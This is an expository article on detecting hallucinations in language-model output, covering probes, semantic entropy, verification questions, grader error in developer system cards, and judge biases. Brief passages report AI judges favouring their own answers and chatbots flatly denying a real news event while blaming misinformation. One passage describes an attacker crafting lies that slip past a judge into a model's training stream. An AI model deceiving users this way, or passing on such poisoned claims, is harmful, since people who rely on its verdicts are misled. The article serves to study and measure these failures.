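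An early mistake in a long answer can also make later mistakes look stable. If a model has wrongly written that an engineer was born in Ohio, it may then name an Ohio school with little uncertainty. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims by four Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first claim in a run, and there were nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones.

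This is a single-author preprint, and the drop doesn't show how many errors the method would miss. If true claims in the same positions also score lower, lowering the threshold would catch some of those errors. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a good reason to check each claim separately instead of asking the model to continue from its draft.

### Asking verification questions separately

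In Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala et al., 2024), a model checks its own draft by writing questions that test the draft's claims. It answers each question without seeing the draft, then revises the draft where the answers conflict with it.

A draft might falsely claim that Marie Curie won her 1911 Nobel Prize for building mobile X-ray units. If the model rereads the draft to check whether it is correct, it may agree because the text already contains that answer. The separate question "Why did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize?" doesn't suggest an answer. If the model can recall her work on radium and polonium, it will probably give that as the reason, and the conflict with the draft exposes the error.

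The question has to leave out the detail that is in doubt. For example, "Did Marie Curie win the 1911 prize for X-ray units?" would repeat the mistake. The planning step can also fail to produce a question for a claim, which then goes unchecked.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* lists the technique among several safeguards for medical use, alongside semantic entropy and answers based on approved documents. It seems right to combine it with other safeguards, because the model answers its verification questions from the same memory that produced the draft, so a misconception it has learned will pass the check. Vazhentsev and colleagues cite an analysis by Kamoi and colleagues, which found that models generally don't correct themselves well without outside feedback. Liu and Wang also note the cost of the extra model calls.

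### Probes that read the model's activations

While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer and for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict from these numbers whether a claim is false. In its simplest form,

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **h** is the list of activations for one token, **w** and *b* are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost and can raise a flag while the model is still writing.

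In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They chose these details, which they call entities, because each takes up a definite stretch of text. A claim, by contrast, is often unclear until the end of the sentence.

To make training data for their probe, Obeso and colleagues had models write long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model with web search, marked the entities in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinated, so the probe learned to treat details the search could not settle as invented. The labels were also noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. In passages with planted errors, the labelling system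 caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two models they studied most closely, the results were:

| Method | AUROC, long answers | Invented entities caught at 10% false alarms | AUROC, trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
| Probe with added weights | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

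The stronger probe adds small sets of extra weights to the model's earlier layers. These weights can change what the model writes, but a penalty during training can keep the changes very small with little loss of accuracy. Both kinds of probe also did well on long medical answers, which were not in their training data. Probes trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC when applied to another model's text, so they seem to detect something more general than patterns specific to one model.

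The third column of the table still implies many false alarms. If one entity in five were invented, 64% of the better probe's flags would be right, but that share would fall to 23% if one in 25 were invented.

Obeso and colleagues also let the probe stop an answer and replace it with "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the 70-billion-parameter Llama attempted about 80% of the questions when the probe could not stop it, and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers conclude that the probes aren't yet reliable enough for practical use.

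Probes that focus on entities can also miss false links between real entities, as in the sentence about Curie's prize. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes may catch some of these errors, but Obeso and colleagues list them as a limitation.

A follow-up, *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), replaces the simple formula with a small neural network that can learn more complicated patterns. It reports better detection than simple probes and a shorter training time. Two other projects try to reduce the computation that semantic entropy requires. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict the entropy from the activations, without collecting ten answers. According to Obeso and colleagues, this is somewhat less accurate than collecting them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) keeps the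 sampling but reduces the computation with a Bayesian estimate.

Probes did not always outperform semantic entropy. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, a probe had an AUROC of 0.687, about 0.1 lower, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different source than the training questions. That probe had only 400 training questions from each dataset, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 labelled answers. More data probably explains much of the difference, but it is still unclear how well probes work on unfamiliar material.

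### How well the signals generalize

In March 2026, Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods for checking claims without outside evidence, using nine datasets and three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini). The verifier was given only the claim, not the question or the rest of the answer. This rules out SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which need the question to collect more answers. The 18 methods rely on word probabilities, direct questions to the model, or activations and related internal signals.

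Most of the methods that need training were trained on a single dataset of short claims based on PopQA, a collection of quiz questions. The other eight datasets test whether these methods also work on other kinds of claims. Some contain template sentences, such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland". Others contain claims taken from long model answers or investigated by professional fact-checkers.

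Vazhentsev and colleagues also built a method called INTRA. At each layer in the middle third of the model, it takes a weighted average of the activations for all the words in the claim, and a simple classifier turns this average into a probability. A second formula combines the results from these layers. The best single layer varied by dataset, and in a test on Llama, combining middle layers worked better than using one of them. The first and last layers did much worse.

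INTRA had the best average AUROC of the closed-book methods that ran on the small models. It scored 0.777 on Llama, 0.728 on Ministral and 0.695 on Phi-4-mini, though three older probes beat it on Phi-4-mini. Asking the same models whether the claim was true, with Google snippets in the prompt, gave 0.777, 0.782 and 0.765, so INTRA matched the search-based check on Llama but did worse on the other two models.

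Even on Llama, the tie depends on the mix of datasets. The table shows six of the nine:

| Claims | INTRA | Llama with search | GPT-4.1 without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, the kind INTRA was trained on | 0.893 | 0.728 | 0.847 |
| Template sentences about cities | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Long answers on obscure subjects | 0.735 | 0.710 | 0.818 |
| Long answers on popular subjects | 0.664 | 0.727 | 0.870 |
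| Claims from AVeriTeC, investigated by fact-checkers | 0.667 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
| Fact-checked claims in 25 languages | 0.571 | 0.733 | 0.628 |

Without PopQA, the search-based check would lead 0.783 to 0.762. INTRA did worst on claims that people had actually made and disputed, which a fact-checker would most want help with. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, averaged 0.840 without search, so a model's knowledge seems to matter more than the method used to read its activations.

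Methods based on word probabilities were least useful on rare subjects and improved as the subjects became better known. A model gives an unusual name a low probability whether or not the claim about it is true. INTRA did best at every level of popularity in PopQA, though it was trained on the same kind of questions about other subjects. Asking the model directly also worked fairly well on the rarest subjects.

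Only five of the 25 languages (Indonesian, Romanian, Georgian, Tamil and Portuguese) had enough claims for a stable estimate, and no method was best in more than two of them. Picking the best method after the test also makes its lead look larger than it would be on new claims. When asked directly, the models gave a refusal or something similar instead of a verdict on up to 58% of the non-English claims.

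For long answers, INTRA worked best on those with up to six claims, and asking the model worked best on those with seven to twelve. Vazhentsev and colleagues saw no steady rise in errors towards the end of an answer, but Chakrabarti did, using the same Llama model and questions from the same collection. The two studies differed in how they labelled claims and how they grouped answers by length, and either difference could explain the conflict.

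Several older probes failed outside the setting they were built for. One scored 0.999 on the sentences about cities, which were among the datasets used to introduce it, but only 0.563 on long answers about obscure subjects and 0.516 on the multilingual claims. A high published score is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on kinds of text it hasn't been tested on.

### What an impossibility proof rules out

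Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether any program could learn to detect false output from examples of correct text alone. They proved that in most cases it could not, under the following assumptions:

- Every possible statement is either true or false. The true ones form a set *K*, one of a list of candidate "worlds" that the detector knows.
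- The detector sees true statements from *K* one at a time, in any order, possibly with repeats. Every true statement appears sooner or later.
- The model's possible outputs form a set *G*. The detector may ask whether any particular statement belongs to *G*.
- The detector succeeds if, after some finite time, it permanently gives the right answer to one question: does *G* contain anything outside *K*?

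They proved that a detector exists for a list of worlds if and only if a learner could work out from the same examples which world is the real one. E. Mark Gold introduced the learner's problem in the 1960s, and mathematicians have studied it since. In 1980 Dana Angluin characterized the lists for which it can be solved, and few lists meet her conditions.

In one direction of the proof, the learner has identified the real world, so the detector can search all possible statements for one that the model would produce but that world excludes. In the other direction, the learner runs the detector on each candidate world as if it were the model's output. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a true statement, and the detector rules out any that contains a false one. The first candidate to pass both tests is the real world.

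An idealized archive shows why true examples are not enough. Its letters are numbered from 1, and it may end at any number or go on forever. A model outputs the claim that the archive is endless, and a detector must judge that claim using only true statements that particular letters exist. If the archive is endless, the detector must at some point accept the claim. Suppose it does so after letter 50. If the examples then only repeat the first 50 letters, the detector must reverse its verdict, because the archive may end there. Letter 51 can then appear, and some sequence of true examples will keep the verdict changing forever. The detector never receives a statement that letter 51 does not exist, so it can't distinguish a false claim from a true one that hasn't come up yet.

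(Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with worlds made up of the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and state that no detector exists for them. That appears to be a slip. The greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far settles on the right world after finitely many examples. The theorem itself is unaffected.)

Labelled errors change the result. If the detector eventually sees every possible statement, each marked true or false, it can succeed for any list of worlds. It reports an error when it finds a statement marked false that the model would produce. But this amounts to looking claims up in a list that eventually contains everything. The proof doesn't show that a detector can learn from some errors to recognize others, as a probe must, and it gives no estimate of how many labels would be enough.

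Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications strengthen the negative result, because real detectors must also handle errors in their training data, limited computing power and statements that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. That is fair for those assumptions, but others make the task harder than it is in practice. The theorem requires a verdict that is eventually perfect, while a verifier can be useful with an AUROC of 0.9. The theorem's verdict is also on the model as a whole, whereas users need to know which of its claims are false. Finally, the detector in the theorem can't search for evidence on a doubtful statement.

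So the methods above may still work despite this result. Semantic entropy needs no labelled errors and catches many unstable guesses, though it isn't meant to catch every error. The theorem does give reason to doubt that more correct text alone will produce a reliable detector, and it is consistent with the practice of training probes on labelled errors. For future work, Karbasi and colleagues suggest the easier goal of detecting whether the share of false output exceeds a chosen limit.

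## How far a model's verdict on a claim can be trusted

When a developer reports that a model gets 5% of its claims wrong, the figure usually comes from another model's verdicts. The grading model also makes mistakes, which can make the published figure too high or too low.

### What a developer's error rate measures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company graded a model it has since replaced. GPT-5 and older models answered prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing switched on. A grading model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI published these results:

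| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Only the first column includes minor errors. At these rates, gpt-5-thinking made about one wrong claim per three responses, but only one response in 21 had a major error. Unless the errors were heavily concentrated in a few responses, most were minor, so the second column depends a lot on how the grader separates major errors from minor ones.

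To test the grader, OpenAI had people judge the extracted claims, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, and DeepMind reported a similar pattern for SAFE. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the disagreements the grader got right, and inspecting only disagreements misses the claims that both the grader and the people got wrong. If the grader was right in three quarters of the disagreements, it was right on at most 94% of all the claims.

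The 75% agreement rate probably doesn't apply to ordinary answers. In the table, the grader faulted at most 13% of claims. If that were also true of the sample used to measure agreement, at least 12 of the 25 points of disagreement would have to be claims that people called wrong and the grader accepted. That is unlikely for a grader that finds more errors than people do, so the sample probably contained an unusually large share of flagged claims.

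A grader's mistakes affect a published rate in a predictable way. If *p* is the true share of false claims, *r* the grader's recall and *f* the share of true claims it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

*m* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), so *p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

The table below applies this to two of OpenAI's figures, using invented values for the grader:

| Grader | gpt-5-thinking, true rate | o3, true rate | Ratio |
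|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 4.5% | 12.7% | 2.8 |
| Catches 80% of false claims, flags 2% of true ones | 3.2% | 13.7% | 4.3 |
| Catches 60% of false claims, flags no true ones | 7.5% | 21.2% | 2.8 |

The newer model does better in every case, as long as *r* and *f* are the same for both models. The rates are much less certain than this ranking.

OpenAI used o3 to grade long answers to questions from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. First, o3 listed every factual claim in the answer that was relevant to the question. Then copies of o3 that could browse the web received the claims in batches of ten, along with the question and the full answer, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. An answer with 50 claims needs six calls to the model, not counting the searches.

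The "unsure" verdict separates unresolved claims from false ones, but the error rate depends on how unsure claims are counted. If o3 marks 90 claims true, 4 false and 6 unsure, the error rate is 4% if unsure claims count as correct, 10% if they count as errors, and 4.3% if they are left out.

### Conversations that users had flagged

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test of a newer model, using anonymized ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model. The test measures whether the new model's response contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported.

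The second measure has an advantage over the GPT-5 test because a person, not a model, found each error. But users report only the errors they notice, and their reports can be wrong.

OpenAI warns that the rates don't describe ordinary use. It chose the conversations because a model had already failed on them, so they contain far more difficult questions than usual.

The selection may also favour the new model. If two models are equally accurate overall but have learned different misconceptions, a test built from the first model's reported errors would include its misconceptions and few of the second's, so the second would look better. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol's conversations were among those flagged, part of that gap may come from the selection.

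The published hallucination rates also changed during the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), an article in Fortune, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement from September 3. The first copies gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. A copy from that evening gave 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day the original figures were back. Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the original figures and 4.7 times Astra's in the evening copy.

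OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. But both models' rates fell and rose together, which suggests that someone changed the test or its settings. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination test and omits the number of test items. That number matters because a rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points with 500 conversations and 0.6 with 5,000.

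### Verdicts that change on repetition

A model can give different verdicts on the same claim. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true or false. They ran this test with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and repeated it with GPT-5 mini in 2025. They counted a verdict as correct if it matched the article's finding.

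GPT-5 mini judged hypotheses correctly 80% of the time. Over ten attempts at each hypothesis, it was right every time on 72.9% of them and wrong every time on 13.9%, and it changed its verdict on the remaining 13.2%. Cicek said in a news release quoted by HealthDay (2026) that in several cases ChatGPT had answered "true" five times and "false" five times.

Random changes in a model's verdict matter less to a developer averaging thousands of verdicts than to a reader who sees one. Asking several times and taking the majority helps if the model usually gets the claim right. If it is right 70% of the time on a particular claim, the majority of five verdicts will be right 84% of the time, but if it is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right only 16% of the time. Voting can't correct the verdicts on claims that GPT-5 mini got wrong every time.

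Those stable errors leaned toward "true". When a study had not supported its hypothesis, GPT-5 mini gave the right verdict only 16.4% of the time. Its overall accuracy could reach 80% only if at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so a program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76%. Cicek and colleagues compare the model with a coin toss, which makes it look better than it was.

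The task was hard because the model had to guess each study's result from a single sentence. Cicek and colleagues also acknowledge that a published result doesn't prove a hypothesis true or false. The experiment is better evidence of a tendency to answer "true" than of the error rate of a verifier with search.

### Judges that reject too much

Other judges lean the opposite way. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (October 2026), Metales and Grabenheinrich studied small models that learn from a stream of claims, some of them false. A judge had to approve each claim before the model could learn it. The judge answered "true" or "false", and for some claims it received a sentence from a trusted source.

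The table gives the share of claims that two judges accepted: phi4, with 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion.

| Claim | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False, about a well-known fact | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| False, about an invented person | 0.5% | 0% |
| True, about an invented person, with a source | 99% | 65% |
| True, about an invented person, no source | 0% | 0% |
| Update to a well-known fact, with a source | 30% | 40% |
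| Update to a well-known fact, no source | 4% | 1% |

Both judges rejected every true claim about an invented person when no source was given. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model from Google, rejected almost all of them. Caution was reasonable, because nobody could have known whether these claims were true. But the judges had no option to answer "not enough evidence", which would have been the right verdict, so they gave unsupported claims the same label as false ones.

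The results for updates are more worrying. To create each update, Metales and Grabenheinrich replaced a real fact with a different one and treated the new version as true for the experiment. The instructions said that any source given to the judges was correct, but phi4 still rejected 70% of the updates that came with a source, and Llama rejected 60%. The judges relied on their training instead of the evidence provided.

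The original facts were still true in the real world, so resisting the updates made some sense. But if a fact really has changed since a judge was trained, the judge might reject a correct report of the change in the same way, because the report conflicts with what the judge learned.

The two studies suggest that whether a judge tends to accept or reject claims depends on the claims and the instructions. GPT-5 mini accepted most of the unsupported hypotheses, perhaps because researchers tend to propose plausible ones. The judges in the later study rejected claims about people unfamiliar to them. An accuracy figure can hide either tendency, so a developer needs to measure recall and false alarms separately, on the kind of claims the judge will check.

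A judge's bias also matters when a model learns from its verdicts. In another experiment, Metales and Grabenheinrich simulated judges that were right 60% to 90% of the time and always made the same mistake on the same claim. The model learned nearly every false claim that the judge approved and very few others.

### Judging answers from the same model

A judge may be too lenient towards its own text or text from similar models, a bias that researchers call self-preference. This bias would distort comparisons between models, because the judge's recall would be lower for some models than for others.

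Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a study of when to trust models as judges. They had two models answer 2,000 questions from each of four sets, and had four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters judge whether the answers were correct. The table gives the judges' accuracy, averaged here over the four sets.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, no search | Qwen3-8B's answers, with search | Llama 3.1 70B's answers, no search | Llama 3.1 70B's answers, with search |
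|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 76% | 65% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 82% | 67% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 68% | 82% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 82% | 66% | 73% |

Qwen3-8B and the small Llama judge were about equally accurate on answers from the large Llama model. Without search, Qwen3-8B was 12 points less accurate than the small Llama judge on answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself. This gap disappeared when both judges could read search results.

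Badshah and colleagues did not design this to test self-preference, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the judge was lenient. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3-8B judged its answers with the same faulty knowledge that had produced them. A shared model family doesn't explain much either, because Qwen3-14B, from the same family, did nearly as well as the Llama judge. Developers should be most careful when a model judges its own answers from memory.

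OpenAI's test with o3 gives some reassurance. The model graded both its own answers and those of its successor, gpt-5-thinking, and OpenAI reports that it found over five times as many errors in its own. If o3 graded its own answers more leniently, the real gap was even larger. But o3 would also miss any misconception it shared with gpt-5-thinking.

### Errors that several models share

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of two judges misses a share *m* of false claims, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, then both miss

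*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 10%, both judges would miss 1% of false claims if their errors were independent, but 5.5% if the correlation were 0.5.

The legal test by Demir and Canbaz suggests that models' errors can overlap heavily. A majority of their seven models were wrong on 4.7% of the claims, whereas independent errors at the same accuracies would have produced a wrong majority on about 0.1%. These shared errors don't necessarily mean that the models learned the same falsehoods, since some claims are harder than others for any reader and some labels may have been wrong.

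Metales and Grabenheinrich looked at whether a judge and a different kind of check miss the same lies. The second check held back any claim to which the learning model, before training, gave a much lower probability than to its own answer. It stopped 77% of all lies about well-known facts, but only 62% of the 42 cases in which such a lie had fooled a judge. These cases involved just 28 different claims, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

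An attacker can exploit this kind of check. In a further analysis, an attacker with access to the learning model submitted only lies that would pass the second check, and the share of submitted lies that got past both that check and phi4 rose from 2.6% to 11.5%.

### Wrong labels in the tests

Benchmarks that rank verifiers contain errors too. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and a verifier with true accuracy *a* makes its mistakes independently of the labels, its measured accuracy is

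*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

When 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect verifier scores 90%, one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The label errors make all three scores too low but don't change how the verifiers rank.

A verifier that makes the same mistakes as the labels can score higher than a more accurate one. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a verifier that makes exactly those mistakes would score 100%, while one that is right on every claim would score 90%. This is a risk whenever a model supplies the labels, because a verifier trained on similar text may make the same errors as that model.

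Badshah and colleagues show how much the method of labeling answers as correct or incorrect can matter. They used three methods: exact match with a reference answer, overlap in wording with it, and a language model's judgment of whether the meaning was the same. The first two marked many correct answers as wrong because they were phrased differently, so a judge that accepted those answers seemed mistaken. On one set of questions, their scheme for keeping only reliable verdicts, described below, kept 56% of verdicts with the language model's labels and none with the other two kinds.

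The model's labels were probably the best of the three here, but any mistakes it made would be harder to notice than a spelling mismatch. To correct such mistakes, people usually review the claims on which strong verifiers disagree with the label, but this misses the labels that the verifiers also get wrong.

### Whether models can check models

One reason to use a model as a verifier is that it can check thousands of claims that nobody would pay people to check. Human checkers miss errors too. Checking a claim can also be easier than writing it. A model writing a biography from memory has to recall every detail, while a verifier receives one finished claim and can look it up.

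Results from Badshah and colleagues suggest that a verifier's advantage over the writer depends on being able to look things up, and that a verifier working from memory is in much the same position as the writer. Without search, the verifiers' average accuracy was between 55% and 69%, so the worst were not much better than chance. With search, it was between 73% and 82%.

The main objection to checking models with other models is that the process is circular. A developer might have an older model grade a newer one and test the grader on labels from a third model. If all three had learned the same falsehood, no stage would catch it, and the published error rate would be lowest where the models shared the same errors.

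The objection is weaker when part of the process doesn't depend on a model's beliefs. Search results help, though a judge can ignore them, as the experiment with updates showed. Planted errors give a developer claims known to be false, but they may be easier to spot than natural errors. Using a judge from another developer reduces self-preference but does little about misconceptions common on the web.

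The best safeguard is probably for people to check a random sample of the verdicts without seeing what the grader decided. The sample has to include claims the grader accepted. Suppose a grader flags 4.5% of claims, and people find that 160 of 200 flagged claims and 10 of 1,000 accepted claims are false. Only 1% of the accepted claims are false, but accepted claims are so much more common that the grader misses about a fifth of all false claims (a recall of 79%).

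### Judge, retrieve or abstain

A verifier can also decline to give a verdict when it is likely to be wrong. In August 2026, Badshah and colleagues proposed a way to do this while keeping the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. Their scheme works as follows:

1. The judge reads a question and an answer and says whether the answer is true or false. A program calculates the judge's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to the two words.
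2. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the program accepts the verdict.
3. Otherwise, the program searches the web for the question and gives the judge the top three results. The judge gives a new verdict, and the program accepts it if the uncertainty is below a second threshold.
4. If the judge is still too uncertain, the program abstains and marks the answer for human review.

If the judge gives "true" a probability of *q*, the uncertainty is −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). It is 0.06 when the judge gives either verdict a probability of 99%, 0.61 at 70%, and 0.69, the maximum, at 50%.

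The researchers set the thresholds using answers with known labels. For each pair of thresholds, they count the verdicts the scheme would accept and the mistakes among them. They then calculate an upper limit on the true error rate with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard technique from 1934. This limit is the highest error rate at which so few mistakes would still have at least a 5% chance. For example, 40 mistakes in 500 verdicts is a rate of 8%, but the upper limit is about 10.3%, so this pair would fail a 10% target. Even with no mistakes, a pair needs at least 29 accepted verdicts to meet that target. The researchers choose the passing pair that accepts the most verdicts.

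#### What the guarantee covers

The upper limit holds with 95% confidence for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. It applies only if new questions resemble the labelled ones and both the judge and the model that wrote the answers stay the same. Search results can change as long as this doesn't alter the judge's error rate.

But Badshah and colleagues choose the thresholds by trying up to a million pairs on the same 1,000 labelled answers, so some pairs will pass by luck. They acknowledge this and also test a stricter version that corrects for the number of pairs. The table gives the share of verdicts that each version accepts at a 20% error limit when Qwen3-8B judges its own answers.

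| Questions | No search | With search when unsure | With search, corrected for the number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

At a 10% limit, the uncorrected version accepts 63%, 2%, 87% and 4% of the verdicts on the four sets, while the corrected version accepts almost none. Badshah and colleagues argue that the correction is far too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers. They are right, but the uncorrected version, which is more useful, has no proof.

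In practice, the uncorrected version's average error rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed at or below the target for every combination of models and questions. The error rate on single splits varied by one or two points, so some of them probably exceeded the target. The thresholds still worked when the researchers repeated the searches three months later, although many of the search results had changed.

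Even a valid limit on the error rate doesn't ensure that flags are reliable, because it covers all accepted verdicts together, and most of them may be "true". If the scheme accepted 900 "true" verdicts with 40 mistakes and 100 "false" verdicts with 60 mistakes, it would meet a 10% limit even though 60% of its flags were wrong. A developer who wants reliable flags would need a separate limit for "false" verdicts.

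The limit also applies to disagreement with the labels. In the main tests, another small Qwen model produced these labels by comparing each answer with a reference. The tests used short answers to separate questions, but claims from one long answer often share an error, so the limit would be too optimistic unless a developer calibrated on whole answers.

#### Where the gains come from and what still goes wrong

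The scheme reached full coverage at a 20% error limit on TriviaQA and PopQA, but Qwen3-8B with search was already right on 84% and 88% of the questions, so accepting every answer would have met the limit. On Llama 70B's answers to HotpotQA, which often require combining facts from several pages, the best judge accepted only 53% at the same limit.

Search evidence may also help less than Badshah and colleagues claim. They ran a control in which the judge got the instructions for the search step but no search results. They write that without retrieval, coverage on HotpotQA was at most 7% at the 20% limit, but their table lists 57% for this control. If the table is right, most of the rise from 5% to 74% came from the new instructions. On TriviaQA, coverage in the same control reached 83%.

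A better measure of uncertainty helped more at strict limits. At a 10% limit, training a small add-on to predict whether the judge's verdict was correct raised coverage on HotpotQA from 4% to 44%.

Badshah and colleagues describe several kinds of error that remain after a search. An ambiguous question can lead to pages on the wrong subject, or the snippets can lack the one fact that matters. Sometimes the judge returns "false" because the evidence supports the answer but doesn't contain its exact words. Other apparent errors are correct verdicts compared against a wrong label. Searching made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, and the second threshold is meant to catch these cases.

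The scheme searches only when the judge's first verdict is uncertain enough, so a mistake made with high confidence would go unchecked. In one example where it did search, the judge, Qwen3-14B, had first accepted the claim that Steve Carell voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, calling it "a well-documented fact". It changed its verdict after the search results listed Johnny Depp instead.

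## What goes wrong when the verifier lacks context

A verifier can reason correctly and still reach the wrong verdict if the evidence that would settle a claim never reaches it. Suppose that a ferry company's chatbot sends a customer this invented answer:

> The Sunday ferry leaves at 7:40. Yesterday the company announced that it will stop carrying dogs. You have paid for your booking in full, and you told me earlier that you are bringing a bicycle. Bicycles travel free.

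Everything here is true except the last sentence. The chatbot took that from the company's 2023 conditions, and newer conditions have since introduced a charge for bicycles. A verifier could get all five claims wrong, each for a different reason:

| Claim | What the verifier lacks | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry leaves at 7:40 | The timetable is online, but the search returned only travel blogs | False alarm |
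| The company announced a ban on dogs | The news is more recent than the verifier's knowledge cutoff, and the verifier didn't search | False alarm |
| The customer has paid in full | Only the company's private booking system records the payment | False alarm |
| The customer mentioned a bicycle | The verifier received the answer but not the earlier messages | False alarm |
| Bicycles travel free | The company's list of documents still shows the 2023 conditions as current | Miss |

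The verifier could find the timetable with a better query, but no query will find the payment. The bicycle charge is the most dangerous case because the verifier has a document that supports the claim and sees no sign that anything is missing.

Verifiers sometimes give wrong verdicts even when they have enough evidence. To improve EAVer, the system that searches only when its confidence is low, Zheng and colleagues collected 794 training examples from runs in which the model had found enough evidence but still gave wrong verdicts. In about half of them it had accepted unsupported claims, and in the rest it had rejected supported ones. The researchers picked these cases on purpose, so the number doesn't show how common such errors are.

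### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a claim is 90% likely to be true before anyone checks it. A search finds apparent support 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Out of 1,000 such claims, 900 are true, and the search finds no support for 180 of them. It also finds no support for 95 of the 100 false ones. So 180 of the 275 unsupported claims are true, which means a failed search lowers the probability that a claim is true from 90% to about 65%. A product that labelled all 275 claims "false" would be wrong about most of them.

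In general, if *s* is the chance of finding support for a true claim and *u* the chance of finding it for a false one, then after a search that finds nothing

odds that the claim is true = earlier odds × (1 − *s*) / (1 − *u*)

Here the earlier odds are 9 to 1, and 9 × 0.2 / 0.95 gives about 1.9 to 1. The result depends mostly on *s*, which varies a great deal from one kind of claim to another. The values below are illustrative, with *u* kept at 5%:

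| Claim, 90% likely to be true beforehand | Chance of finding support if true | Probability after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A local society thanked an engineer in 1937 | 30% | 87% |
| A regional museum opened in 1987 | 80% | 65% |
| A large public company replaced its chief executive last year | 95% | 32% |
| A named physicist won a Nobel Prize | 99% | 9% |

Finding no record of a claim is strong evidence against it if a true claim would almost certainly have left a trace in the place searched. For example, someone missing from a complete list of Nobel laureates has not won the prize. A missing record is much weaker evidence when the claim is about a private conversation, a small organization or something that happened an hour ago.

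Repeating the search helps only if it reaches new material. If a second search in the museum example were independent of the first and also found nothing, the probability would drop from 65% to about 29%, but it would stay at 65% if the second search returned the same pages.

### Chatbots that deny recent events

In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT then blamed the supposed confusion on "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

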